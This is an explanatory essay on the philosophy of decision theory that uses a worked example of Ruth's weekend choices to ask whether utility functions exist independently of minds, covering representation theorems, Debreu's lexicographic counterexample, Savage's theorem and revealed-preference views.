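# Whether utility functions exist when no mind represents them

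## What a utility function is and what it means to say that one exists

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome in a set, so that outcomes higher in some ranking get higher numbers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy and which risks they take. Philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and sometimes to compare how good different states of affairs are. Both speak of a person's utility function, although hardly anyone consults a list of numbers before choosing. It is therefore unclear whether the term refers to something in the person's head or only to a convenient description of the person's preferences, and some philosophers would say it refers to neither.

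### Functions and rankings

In mathematics, a function assigns each member of one set exactly one member of another. It doesn't need a formula; a list of pairs is enough. Suppose Ruth can spend a free Saturday at the beach, in a museum or at home. The list "beach 1, museum 0.7, home 0" is a complete utility function for those three outcomes.

Ruth's own ranking of the days, unlike the list, contains no numbers. Decision theorists describe such a ranking with a preference relation, which holds between two options when the agent finds the first at least as preferable as the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. Ruth strictly prefers the beach to the museum if she finds the beach at least as preferable as the museum but not vice versa. She is indifferent between two days if she finds each at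 least as preferable as the other. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it takes to have a preference. In her survey chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the two usual readings of a preference, as a disposition to choose one option over the other or as a judgement that one is more worth choosing. Ruth could have either without thinking of a number.

A function u represents Ruth's preference relation if, for any options A and B, u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when she finds A at least as preferable as B. If she likes the beach best and home least, the list above represents her preferences. For a finite set of options, such a function always exists if she can compare every pair and her comparisons are transitive (if A is at least as preferable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferable as C). This is the simplest of the results that decision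 theorists call representation theorems.

### Order and distance

Many other lists pass the same test. The numbers 1, 0.1 and 0 put the days in the same order, and so do 500, 3 and −2. When only the order of the numbers counts, economists call the utility ordinal, and any change that keeps the order the same gives an equally good function. You therefore can't tell from an ordinal function whether the museum is nearly as good as the beach or barely better than staying in.

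The gap matters when there is risk. Suppose Ruth must choose between the museum and a coin flip that decides whether she goes to the beach or stays home. On the original numbers, the coin flip averages 0.5, less than the museum's 0.7. On the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0, the coin flip still averages 0.5, but the museum is only 0.1. Both lists fit her ranking of the three days, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which she would choose.

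Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, suggested filling the gap with lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If Ruth is offered a lottery between the beach and home, we can raise the chance of the beach until she is indifferent between the lottery and the museum. If this happens at 70 per cent, and the beach has a utility of 1 and home 0, the lottery's expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the museum's utility is also 0.7. If she had been indifferent at 10 per cent, the museum's utility would have been 0.1. This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility, an assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced with conditions on her preferences.

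The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale were arbitrary. If home is 1 and the beach is 5, the museum is 3.8, because every new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. These transformations preserve the ratios of differences between utilities, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, and this is what makes a utility function cardinal.

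| Function | Beach | Museum | Home | Order of the days | Beach–museum gap to museum–home gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | beach, museum, home | 3 to 7 |
| Rescaled | 5 | 3.8 | 1 | beach, museum, home | 3 to 7 |
| Squeezed | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | beach, museum, home | 9 to 1 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | home, museum, beach | 3 to 7 |

The reversed function keeps the ratio and turns the order over, which is why the multiplier has to be positive.

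Cardinal utility has no natural zero, so "Ruth likes the beach 43 per cent more than the museum" is true on the original scale but false on the rescaled one, and therefore doesn't state a fact about Ruth. Cardinal utility also doesn't allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people could share every preference, including preferences over lotteries, even if the options range from torment to bliss for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

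### Two senses of "represent"

So far "represent" has meant a match between numbers and an order. House numbers represent the order of the houses along a street in this sense, and would still do so if every resident forgot them. Psychologists and philosophers of mind use the word differently, for what a state of a mind or brain does when it encodes some content. Ruth's memory of the street is a mental representation. A state of her brain that encoded how much a day at the beach is worth to her would be one too.

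Two senses of "represents" are easy to confuse. "A utility function represents Ruth's preferences" means that some numbers fit her ranking, whereas "Ruth represents her preferences with a utility function" is a hypothesis about her psychology. Thoma notes that if an agent's preferences have the right structure, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, but we may also be able to represent her in some other way, and it is not clear why the expected utility representation should be the one that gives her actual desires.

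In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow squares every utility and describes the person as maximising the expected value of the square root. Ruth's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 become 1, 0.49 and 0. The lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the beach scores 0.7 × √1 = 0.7 and the museum scores √0.49 = 0.7, so she is still indifferent between them. The new description is clumsier but fits all her choices equally well, so her choices alone give as much reason to look for 0.49 in her head as to look for 0.7.

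Thoma suggests how a defender of real desires might reply. Suppose there are independent grounds for thinking that people have degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and that they should maximize the expected satisfaction of their desires. If preferences are also closely related to desires, then the numbers recovered from someone's preferences probably correspond to her desires. The reply seems reasonable, but its premises about people need support from outside the mathematics.

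### Three claims that come apart

When someone asserts that a utility function exists, the assertion could be any of the following.

1. The mathematical claim: the function exists as a mathematical object, in whatever way numbers and sets exist.
2. The ranking claim: the function represents a particular ranking, which may be a person's, an idealised agent's or a ranking of outcomes by how good they are.
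3. The mental claim: some mind encodes the function.

The reversed function, with the beach at 0, the museum at 0.3 and home at 1, separates the mathematical claim from the other two. It is as much a function as the original, and would be even if every person who ever lived preferred the beach. It does represent a ranking, with home first and the beach last, but only because any list of numbers can be put in order. Three days can be ranked in thirteen ways, counting ties, and infinitely many functions fit each ranking. The ranking claim has content only if it specifies whose ranking the function represents.

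A utility function need not represent a person's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* notes that "better" and "equal in value to" appear to have the same logical structure whether they express someone's wishes or an objective betterness that matches nobody's wishes. The same mathematics therefore applies to both. If some outcomes are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, a function could represent those facts with no mind involved.

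A person can also have a ranking without having any numbers in mind. Ruth might choose by habit, going outdoors if possible, otherwise somewhere with other people, and staying home only as a last resort. She then always ranks the beach first, the museum second and home third. When someone offers her lotteries she goes by feel, and her feelings balance at 70 per cent. The original function represents her preferences perfectly, though she has never assigned a value to anything. Thoma makes a related distinction between judging an act by expected utility theory and using the theory to decide. An act can count as rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never did the calculation, and people who calculate badly may do better with simple rules of thumb. Ruth's brain might still encode numbers she is unaware of, and only evidence about brains could settle whether it does.

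A utility function can also be stored without representing anyone's preferences. Suppose someone writes the reversed numbers in a notebook and puts it in a drawer. The notebook now stores a utility function, but nobody chooses by it. A mind can store one in the same way. A student could memorize the numbers for an exam and still spend every free Saturday at the beach, and the function would still represent nobody's preferences. Those who believe in utilities in the head mean something stronger than storage. They mean a state that encodes what the outcomes are worth to the agent and helps bring about her preferences.

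### How the word changed its meaning

The claims are easily confused partly because "utility" once named something that people were supposed to feel. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, recounts that Jeremy Bentham used the word for an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and that economists after W. S. Jevons used it for the good that the object produces. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined a "psychophysical machine", the hedonimeter, that would register the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment. According to Beck and Alexandrova, in their *Book review* of Ivan Moscati's history *Measuring Utility* (2018), Jevons and others of that period wanted a unit of utility, like the unit of length, but never found a way to measure one. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that economists who could not measure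 pleasure should confine themselves to order, and preference became the basic notion. Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, dates the arrival of cardinal utility in today's sense to the years from 1909 to 1944, while the ordinal approach was winning, so it is not a leftover from the older view. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern gave it a new basis in preferences among lotteries. By then economists had reversed the older explanation that Ruth prefers the beach because it gives her more utility, and held instead that the beach has more utility because she prefers it.

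Economists still use "utility" in its older sense, for a person's wellbeing, as well as for the value of a function that represents her preferences. Broome blames this double use for much confusion. He recommends calling a person's good her "good" or her "wellbeing", and argues that nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work suggests that their utility measures it.

### What each of the five views affirms

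All sides can accept the mathematical claim in the everyday sense in which there is a prime number between 8 and 12. Platonists go further and hold that mathematical objects exist independently of minds, language and the physical world, so for them the reversed function exists just as much as the one that fits Ruth. Platonism by itself doesn't settle whether the ranking claim or the mental claim is true.

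Constructivists about utility accept the ranking claim, applied to the person's actual preferences. They treat the preferences as basic and the utilities as a description of their pattern, so they don't need the mental claim. Thoma points out that, on this view, someone whose preferences violate the conditions of the representation theorems has no utility function. Realists about utility accept the mental claim. They take utilities to represent a psychological quantity, usually strength of desire, that helps to cause preferences. They will normally accept the ranking claim too, since preferences should reflect what causes them, but they can also say that Ruth has utilities on a day when she fails to maximise them.

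Those who take utility to measure what is better make the ranking claim about the betterness relation, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, whether or not anyone prefers them in that order. Others make the claim about an idealised agent, a hypothetical Ruth with fuller information, better reasoning or more consistent preferences than the real one. Neither group has to find a utility function in the real Ruth's head or in her actual preferences. Several of these positions are compatible. For example, a platonist about the function can be a constructivist about what makes it Ruth's. But constructivists and realists disagree about whether her preferences explain her utilities or the other way round.

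## What the representation theorems prove

The procedure that gave the museum a utility of 0.7 assumed that Ruth ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dropped that assumption. They began with a ranking of lotteries that assigns them no numbers, and proved that any such ranking that meets four conditions matches the order of expected utilities for some function on the outcomes. Decision theorists call these conditions axioms, but many people violate them.

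### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1. L ≽ M means that Ruth likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that she is indifferent between them. The mixture αL + (1 − α)N is the lottery that gives her L with probability α and N otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
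| Completeness | Ruth can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons line up in a single order. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then αL + (1 − α)N ~ M for some α from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. | For 0 < α ≤ 1, L ≽ M exactly when αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N |

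Using this notation also means assuming that a 50 per cent chance of entering a lottery that gives Ruth the beach half the time is the same option as a plain 25 per cent chance of the beach. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would tell the two apart, and the theorem would not apply to her unless we counted the suspense as part of the outcome.

Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs a modest gain. Many people think they have such preferences. They say they would accept no risk of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

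The case for independence is that the part two lotteries share gives no reason to prefer either one. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ruth gets N or the lottery she picked. If she gets N, her pick made no difference, so she may as well choose as if she will get the lottery she picked.

The words "exactly when" in the axiom are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only one direction, that L ≽ M implies the same order for the mixtures, which is slightly too weak. Someone choosing among lotteries between the beach and home might want the beach for certain and regard any lesser chance of it as only as good as staying home. Her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies the one-way condition. But no expected utility function fits her, because a 50 per cent chance of the beach would have to score higher than home. The two-way condition excludes her because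 she strictly prefers the beach to home but is indifferent between the two once each is mixed half and half with home.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The proof needs one consequence of independence. If Ruth strictly prefers L to M, she ranks every mixture that gives both some chance strictly between them. Replacing part of L with M makes it worse, since the rest is unchanged, and replacing the rest with M makes it worse again.

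Because there are finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking has a best outcome and a worst one. If Ruth is indifferent between those two, she is indifferent among all lotteries, and a function that gives every outcome the same number represents her preferences. Otherwise, let R(a) be the lottery that yields the best outcome with probability a and the worst with probability 1 − a. Ruth always prefers a higher a. For example, R(0.35) is an even chance of R(0.7) or the worst outcome, so it is better than the worst outcome but worse than R(0.7). The same reasoning applies whenever a is smaller than b, since R(a) yields R(b) with probability a/b and the worst outcome otherwise.

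Next we find a matching lottery for each outcome. Any outcome x lies between the best and the worst, so by continuity there is a number a such that x ~ R(a). There can't be two such numbers, because the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome would be strictly better than the other. Let u(x) be this number, so u is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

Now take a lottery L that yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Since x₁ ~ R(u(x₁)), independence allows us to put R(u(x₁)) in place of x₁ without making L better or worse for Ruth. We do the same with x₂ and carry on to the end. The only prizes left are then the best outcome and the worst. The first branch contributes p₁ × u(x₁) to the chance of the best outcome, the second contributes p₂ × u(x₂), and so on, which makes the total

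p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the expected utility of L, or EU(L). So L ~ R(EU(L)), and likewise M ~ R(EU(M)) for any other lottery M. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The four axioms are also necessary, which is easier to prove. If some function's expected values match a ranking, the ranking must be complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. Mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions therefore can't reverse their order, which gives independence. Any number between two others is some weighted average of them, which gives continuity.

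### Ruth's numbers and how far her preferences determine them

Ruth is indifferent between the museum and a 70 per cent chance of the beach, with home otherwise. The construction gives the beach 1, the museum 0.7 and home 0. Suppose a friend now offers her a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the beach, a 50 per cent chance of the museum and a 10 per cent chance of home. If we replace the museum by its matching lottery, its 50 per cent splits into 35 per cent for the beach and 15 per cent for home. Altogether the friend's lottery is as good as a 75 per cent chance of the beach. The museum is only as good as a 70 per cent chance, so Ruth takes the lottery. The formula gives the same result:

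0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75, against 0.7 for the museum.

If we multiply every utility by ten and add 20, the beach has 30, the museum 27 and home 20. The lottery's expected utility is now 12 + 13.5 + 2 = 27.5, which is still higher than the museum's 27, and the gap is ten times as wide. If we had instead changed only the museum's utility, from 0.7 to 0.9, the three days would have stayed in order, but the lottery would have scored 0.85 and ranked below the museum. The two tie when the museum's utility is 0.8.

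Only positive affine transformations are safe in this way. Let v be any other function whose expected values match Ruth's ranking. She is indifferent between the museum and the 70 per cent lottery, so v(museum) must equal 0.7 × v(beach) + 0.3 × v(home). The same holds for every outcome and its matching lottery, and rearranging gives

v(x) = v(worst) + u(x) × [v(best) − v(worst)].

The term in brackets is positive, so v is a positive multiple of u plus a constant. The result applies only to functions that we use by taking expected values, so it doesn't cover Arrow's squared utilities, which need a square root in the formula.

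### A conditional result

The theorem proves that if a ranking of lotteries meets the axioms, then a utility function exists. It doesn't prove that anyone's ranking meets them, that anyone has calculated the function, or that Ruth's brain contains it.

The theorem assumes a lot about Ruth's preferences. Even with three outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, one for every way of dividing 100 per cent among them, and she has considered hardly any. Whether she ranks the others depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, she will pick something whenever a choice is forced on her, so completeness is almost guaranteed. If it is a judgement that one option is better, completeness is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and reports that many philosophers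 think rationality doesn't require anyone to be able to make such a comparison.

Violations of independence are easier to measure. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais presented choices like the following, in which one ticket drawn from a hundred determines the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
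| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people strictly prefer B to A because B is safe, and C to D because both are risky and C has the larger prize. No utility function for the three sums of money fits both preferences. We can set the utility of $0 at 0. Preferring B to A then requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring C to D requires the reverse. A defender of expected utility can reply that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. That may save the axiom, but it changes the set of outcomes on which the function is supposed to exist.

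Some arguments for the axioms are arguments that people ought to satisfy them. The best known is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she can trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, which leaves her with what she had at the start but less money. This is a reason for her to change her preferences, but it isn't evidence that they already satisfied the axioms.

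### What proof checkers have verified

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, checked a proof of the theorem with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The proof, set out in Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, covers any finite, non-empty set of outcomes and uses the continuity axiom in the table above. It shows that the axioms imply the existence of the utility function, and vice versa.

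*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses a newer checker, Lean. The checked steps largely follow the proof above. They include the facts about mixtures, the proof that each outcome has exactly one matching lottery, and the definition of u from the matching probabilities. Li outlines the last part of the existence proof (the substitution and the final comparison) in ordinary mathematics. The uniqueness proof is complete.

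Li's continuity axiom differs from the standard one and is too strong. Whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, it requires one mixture of L and N that is strictly better than M and another that is strictly worse. If M is L itself, some mixture must be strictly better than L, but independence places all such mixtures at or below L. The only ranking that satisfies all of Li's axioms is complete indifference. Applying the axiom only when M lies strictly between L and N fixes the problem, and the original theorem is not in doubt, since the Isabelle version uses the standard axiom. The flaw still illustrates how the result is conditional, because Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, even if hardly any ranking satisfies them.

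Li also describes a procedure for extracting utilities from preferences. It needs an oracle, which is a function that takes any two lotteries and returns "true" if the first is at least as preferable as the second, and a proof that the oracle's answers satisfy every axiom. Interviewing Ruth couldn't provide that proof, because finitely many answers can't establish a condition on infinitely many lotteries. The routine that should calculate the utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. The sample oracle, for lotteries over four technology stocks, is also a placeholder and always returns "true". The two happen to agree, because someone who finds every lottery at least as good as every other is indifferent among them all, and assigning 0 to every outcome represents her preferences correctly.

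A working routine would have to find the matching probabilities. In Li's proof, the matching probability for the museum is the greatest lower bound of the chances of the beach that Ruth would strictly prefer to the museum. This bound exists because of a general property of the real numbers, and the proof includes no method for calculating it.

### Rankings that no real-valued function represents

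If Ruth has to rank only sure outcomes, not lotteries, and there are finitely many of them, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that they are not always enough when there are infinitely many sure outcomes.

His counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose each day trip has x hours of sunshine, where x can be any real number from 0 to 12, and a lunch of quality y. Ruth always prefers more sunshine, however small the difference, and considers lunch quality only to break ties. So (x, y) ≻ (x′, y′) if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′. This ranking is complete and transitive.

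Suppose some function u represented Ruth's preferences. For each amount of sunshine x, she prefers a trip with a good lunch, (x, 1), to one with a bad lunch, (x, 0), so u(x, 0) is less than u(x, 1). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can pick one in the gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1) for each x. If x′ is sunnier than x, Ruth prefers even the bad lunch at x′ to the good lunch at x, so the gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each amount of sunshine has a different fraction. But fractions can be arranged in an endless list, first, second, third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 12 can't. There are too few fractions for each amount of sunshine to have its own, so u doesn't exist.

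Ruth's ranking has no utility function because it needs more separate gaps than the number line has room for. The number of trips isn't the cause, since if she simply added x and y, the sum would be a utility function for the same trips. If sunshine is measured in whole minutes, the problem disappears, because "minutes of sunshine, plus a half for a good lunch" represents her preferences between trips with good and bad lunches. Debreu's example shows that a perfectly orderly ranking can lack a utility function, but it gives little reason to think that actual shoppers lack them, since they can't detect arbitrarily small differences in anything.

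A complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function if and only if there is a list of options z₁, z₂, z₃, … such that, whenever x ≻ y, some member z of the list satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. Given such a list, we can construct the function by assigning the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to its members. Each option's score is the total weight of the members it is at least as good as, plus the total weight of those it is strictly better than. Better options always score higher. The lexicographic ranking fails this test because the list would need a separate entry for every amount of sunshine, and no list can include them all.

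Debreu's existence theorem gives a condition that is easier to recognise. If the options form a space like the plane, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, then a continuous utility function exists. Continuity means that, for every option y, a sequence of options at least as good as y can't converge on one that is worse than y, and a sequence of options at most as good as y can't converge on one that is better. Ruth's ranking breaks this rule. A trip with a bad lunch and slightly more sunshine than x beats (x, 1) however slight the difference, but as the difference shrinks to zero, such trips converge on (x, 0), which is worse than (x, 1). Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used Lean to check a closely related theorem for orders that have no gaps, no top and no bottom. They match a countable part of the order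 with the fractions, then assign values to the other options by taking least upper bounds.

These results concern utility functions whose values are real numbers. Rizza shows that lexicographic rankings do have utility functions if the values may come from larger number systems, which include positive quantities too small to add up to 1 however many times we repeat them. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* shows that a ranking of lotteries can violate continuity and still be represented by giving each lottery a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. To compare two lotteries, we compare the first numbers in their lists and go on to the second only if the first numbers tie. For example, a person who would accept no extra risk of death for any sum of money could have a list with survival first and money second. So when decision theorists say that a ranking has no utility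 function, they usually mean that it has none whose values are real numbers.

### Sets of functions for incomplete rankings

A single function fails for a different reason when Ruth can't compare some options. It assigns each option a real number, and any two real numbers can be compared, so it implies a ranking or a tie between options that she can't compare.

Robert Aumann (1962) kept the single function but weakened the link between it and preference. Under his conditions, there is a function u such that if Ruth strictly prefers L to M, L has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. But when L has the higher expected utility, Ruth may prefer L or may not rank the two at all, so we can't recover her ranking from the function.

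Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) dropped completeness but kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They proved that there is then a set U of utility functions such that L ≽ M exactly when L has at least as much expected utility as M under every function in U. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation.

Suppose Ruth's set has two functions. Both give the beach 1 and home 0, but one gives the museum 0.6 and the other 0.9. She prefers a 95 per cent chance of the beach to the museum, and the museum to a 50 per cent chance of the beach, because both functions rank them that way. The first function scores the friend's lottery above the museum, at 0.7 against 0.6, but the second scores it below, at 0.85 against 0.9, so Ruth has no preference between the lottery and the museum.

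On the two functions above, she has no preference between the museum and either a 75 or a 76 per cent chance of the beach. This is not indifference, because if she were indifferent between the museum and the 75 per cent chance, she would prefer the 76 per cent chance to the museum.

The average of the two functions, which gives the museum 0.75, is a function of Aumann's kind. It agrees with every preference Ruth has, but it also ranks the friend's lottery above the museum, by 0.775 to 0.75, and she doesn't. It represents one way she might fill the gaps in her ranking. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, think that incomplete preferences are rational only if some such completion is possible. But until she fills the gaps, nothing in her preferences favours 0.75 over 0.7 or 0.8, so it would be a mistake to say that she has a utility function whose value for the museum we haven't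 yet discovered.

### What Savage added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, as in a raffle. But whether the beach is worth the journey on Saturday depends on the weather, and Ruth has to rely on her own opinion of how likely rain is.

The statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going to the beach, for example, might yield a swim if the day is dry and a soaking if it rains. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts meet his axioms, there is a probability function for the states and a utility function for the outcomes such that the person ranks acts by expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. Ramsey had proposed much the same result in 1926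 without giving a full proof.

The probabilities come from preferences about bets. If Ruth strictly prefers a bet that pays a prize if it stays dry to one that pays the same prize if it rains, that suggests she thinks dry weather more likely. Savage defined thinking it more likely as having this preference, so he needed axioms that separate belief from desire. The value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. The Sure Thing Principle takes the place of the independence axiom and lets her ignore the states in which two acts have the same outcome. Another axiom requires that the states can be divided as finely as the proof needs.

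Savage's theorem requires Ruth to rank even more options. She must have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. If Ruth does rank all of them as the axioms require, Savage's probabilities exist in the same sense as her utilities. They fit her preferences among bets, but she may or may not have degrees of belief that match them.

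## The view that utility is only a summary of preferences

Constructivists about utility think Ruth's utility function only describes her preferences. A contour line on a map describes the shape of a hill, but there is no such line in the ground. On this view, the museum's utility of 0.7 likewise describes Ruth's preferences, so there is no reason to look for it in her head.

### The case for putting preferences first

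Ruth's numbers came from her preferences. The museum got 0.7 because she was indifferent between it and a 70 per cent chance of the beach, so it would be circular to explain her indifference by the 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and remarked in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They had asked which numbers would make the averaging work, rather than finding a quantity in people and then discovering that its average predicts what they choose.

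Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) that an option gets a higher utility because someone prefers it, and warned against saying that she prefers it because its utility is higher. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this mistake the causal utility fallacy. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) describes students who make it after learning to calculate the utility of a coin flip from the utilities of $100 and $0. They conclude that the theory explains preferences for lotteries by preferences for prizes, although the utilities of the prizes already summarise preferences among lotteries.

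Broome's complaint about the double use of "utility" dates from his 1991 paper "Utility". He notes that if the word refers only to a representation of preferences, a person's preferences maximise her utility by definition, whatever she cares about. If Ruth preferred to spend her Saturdays nursing a neighbour she can't stand, doing so would maximise her utility.

Constructivism can also easily explain Arrow's squared utilities. For a constructivist, the original numbers and the squared ones are two ways of writing down the same pattern of preferences, so there is no question of which is correct. Anyone who believes utility is an inner quantity has to find some further fact that makes one of them correct.

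Pareto and his successors had replaced pleasure with preference, but many of them still thought of a preference as a mental evaluation. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to leave the mind out, start from purchases, and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His main assumption, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second doesn't buy the second on another day when she could have afforded the first. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases in 1950. Under mild technical assumptions, a shopper who meets Houthakker's condition buys exactly as if she were maximising a utility function, and the condition makes no reference to her thoughts.

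The best-known recent defence of this view is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), in which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to economists who hoped to test theories of choice with brain scans. They treat "utility maximisation" and "choice" as synonyms, and argue that evidence about brains can't refute a model that makes claims only about choices. By this argument, a scan that found nothing in Ruth's head corresponding to 0.7 wouldn't refute the model.

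### Choices, attitudes and dispositions

Constructivism means different things depending on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, it has a problem when people act on different beliefs. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, Guala (2019) describes two men who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having different preferences, and an observer who doesn't know their beliefs can't tell those preferences apart. She could work out Tony's preferences if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his preferences, but a strict behaviourist may not assume either.

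Savage's theorem recovers probabilities and utilities together, but it starts from preferences among acts. To know which act Tony chose, we still have to know what he thought he would get at each restaurant.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this but argues that it does little damage. Revealed preference theorists need what she calls a limited mentalism about the options they model the agent as choosing between, but they can still interpret preference itself in terms of behaviour. In the pizzeria example, Tony believed he was choosing between Bella Napoli and a closed Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice reveals a preference for Bella Napoli over a closed Pizza Vesuvio, not over an open one. The reply seems right, since his beliefs come in only through the description of the options, though it gives up Samuelson's hope of leaving the mind out entirely. According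 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in that proposal, and he may have changed his mind about it.

One can also treat preferences as attitudes and remain a constructivist about utility. John Hicks and Roy Allen did so in 1934. They argued for removing cardinal utility from economics, but still took people to act purposefully, on real mental evaluations. The philosopher Daniel Hausman understands a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all relevant things considered. Ruth could make such judgements about pairs of days all her life without assigning a number to any day, so a mind may contain preferences but no utilities. Critics of behaviourism such as Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena on a par with electrons. To refute constructivism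 about utility, they would also need to show that the numbers are real.

Guala treats a preference as a disposition to choose, rejecting both of the usual options. The disposition depends on the agent's beliefs, and different mechanisms can produce it in different agents. He compares it to fitness in biology, an abstract property that a beetle and an oak can share even though very different things make them fit.

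Preferences that go round in a circle have no utility function, whether they belong to a group or to one person. Suppose three friends vote on how to spend Saturday. The first ranks beach, museum, home; the second museum, home, beach; the third home, beach, museum. By two votes to one they prefer the beach to the museum, the museum to home, and home to the beach. A single person can have the same pattern of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. Voting rules explain the first circle and facts about attention or taste explain the second, but the theory of choice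 describes both in the same terms.

If the friends' votes always produced a consistent ordering, a utility function would represent the group's preferences, even though the group has no brain to store it in. The dispositional version is the strongest form of constructivism because it covers committees and firms and allows for false beliefs, which refute the simpler view that preference is just choice.

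### Whether a summary can explain a choice

Someone who asks why Ruth went to the beach learns little from the answer that it had the highest utility, if that only means she was disposed to go. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, distinguishes two versions of this complaint. One is that a choice can't explain itself, and the other is that science should give causes where it can, but revealed preference theory gives none. She replies that both rest on a mistaken view of explanation, and that revealed preference theorists should instead adopt unificationism, the view that a theory explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument.

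Ruth's case gives this reply some support. Anyone who knows that she is indifferent at 70 per cent, and that she satisfies the axioms, can predict that she will accept her friend's lottery, which is as good as a 75 per cent chance of the beach. The prediction isn't circular, because the number came from a different choice. The same number can be used to predict her choices among infinitely many lotteries.

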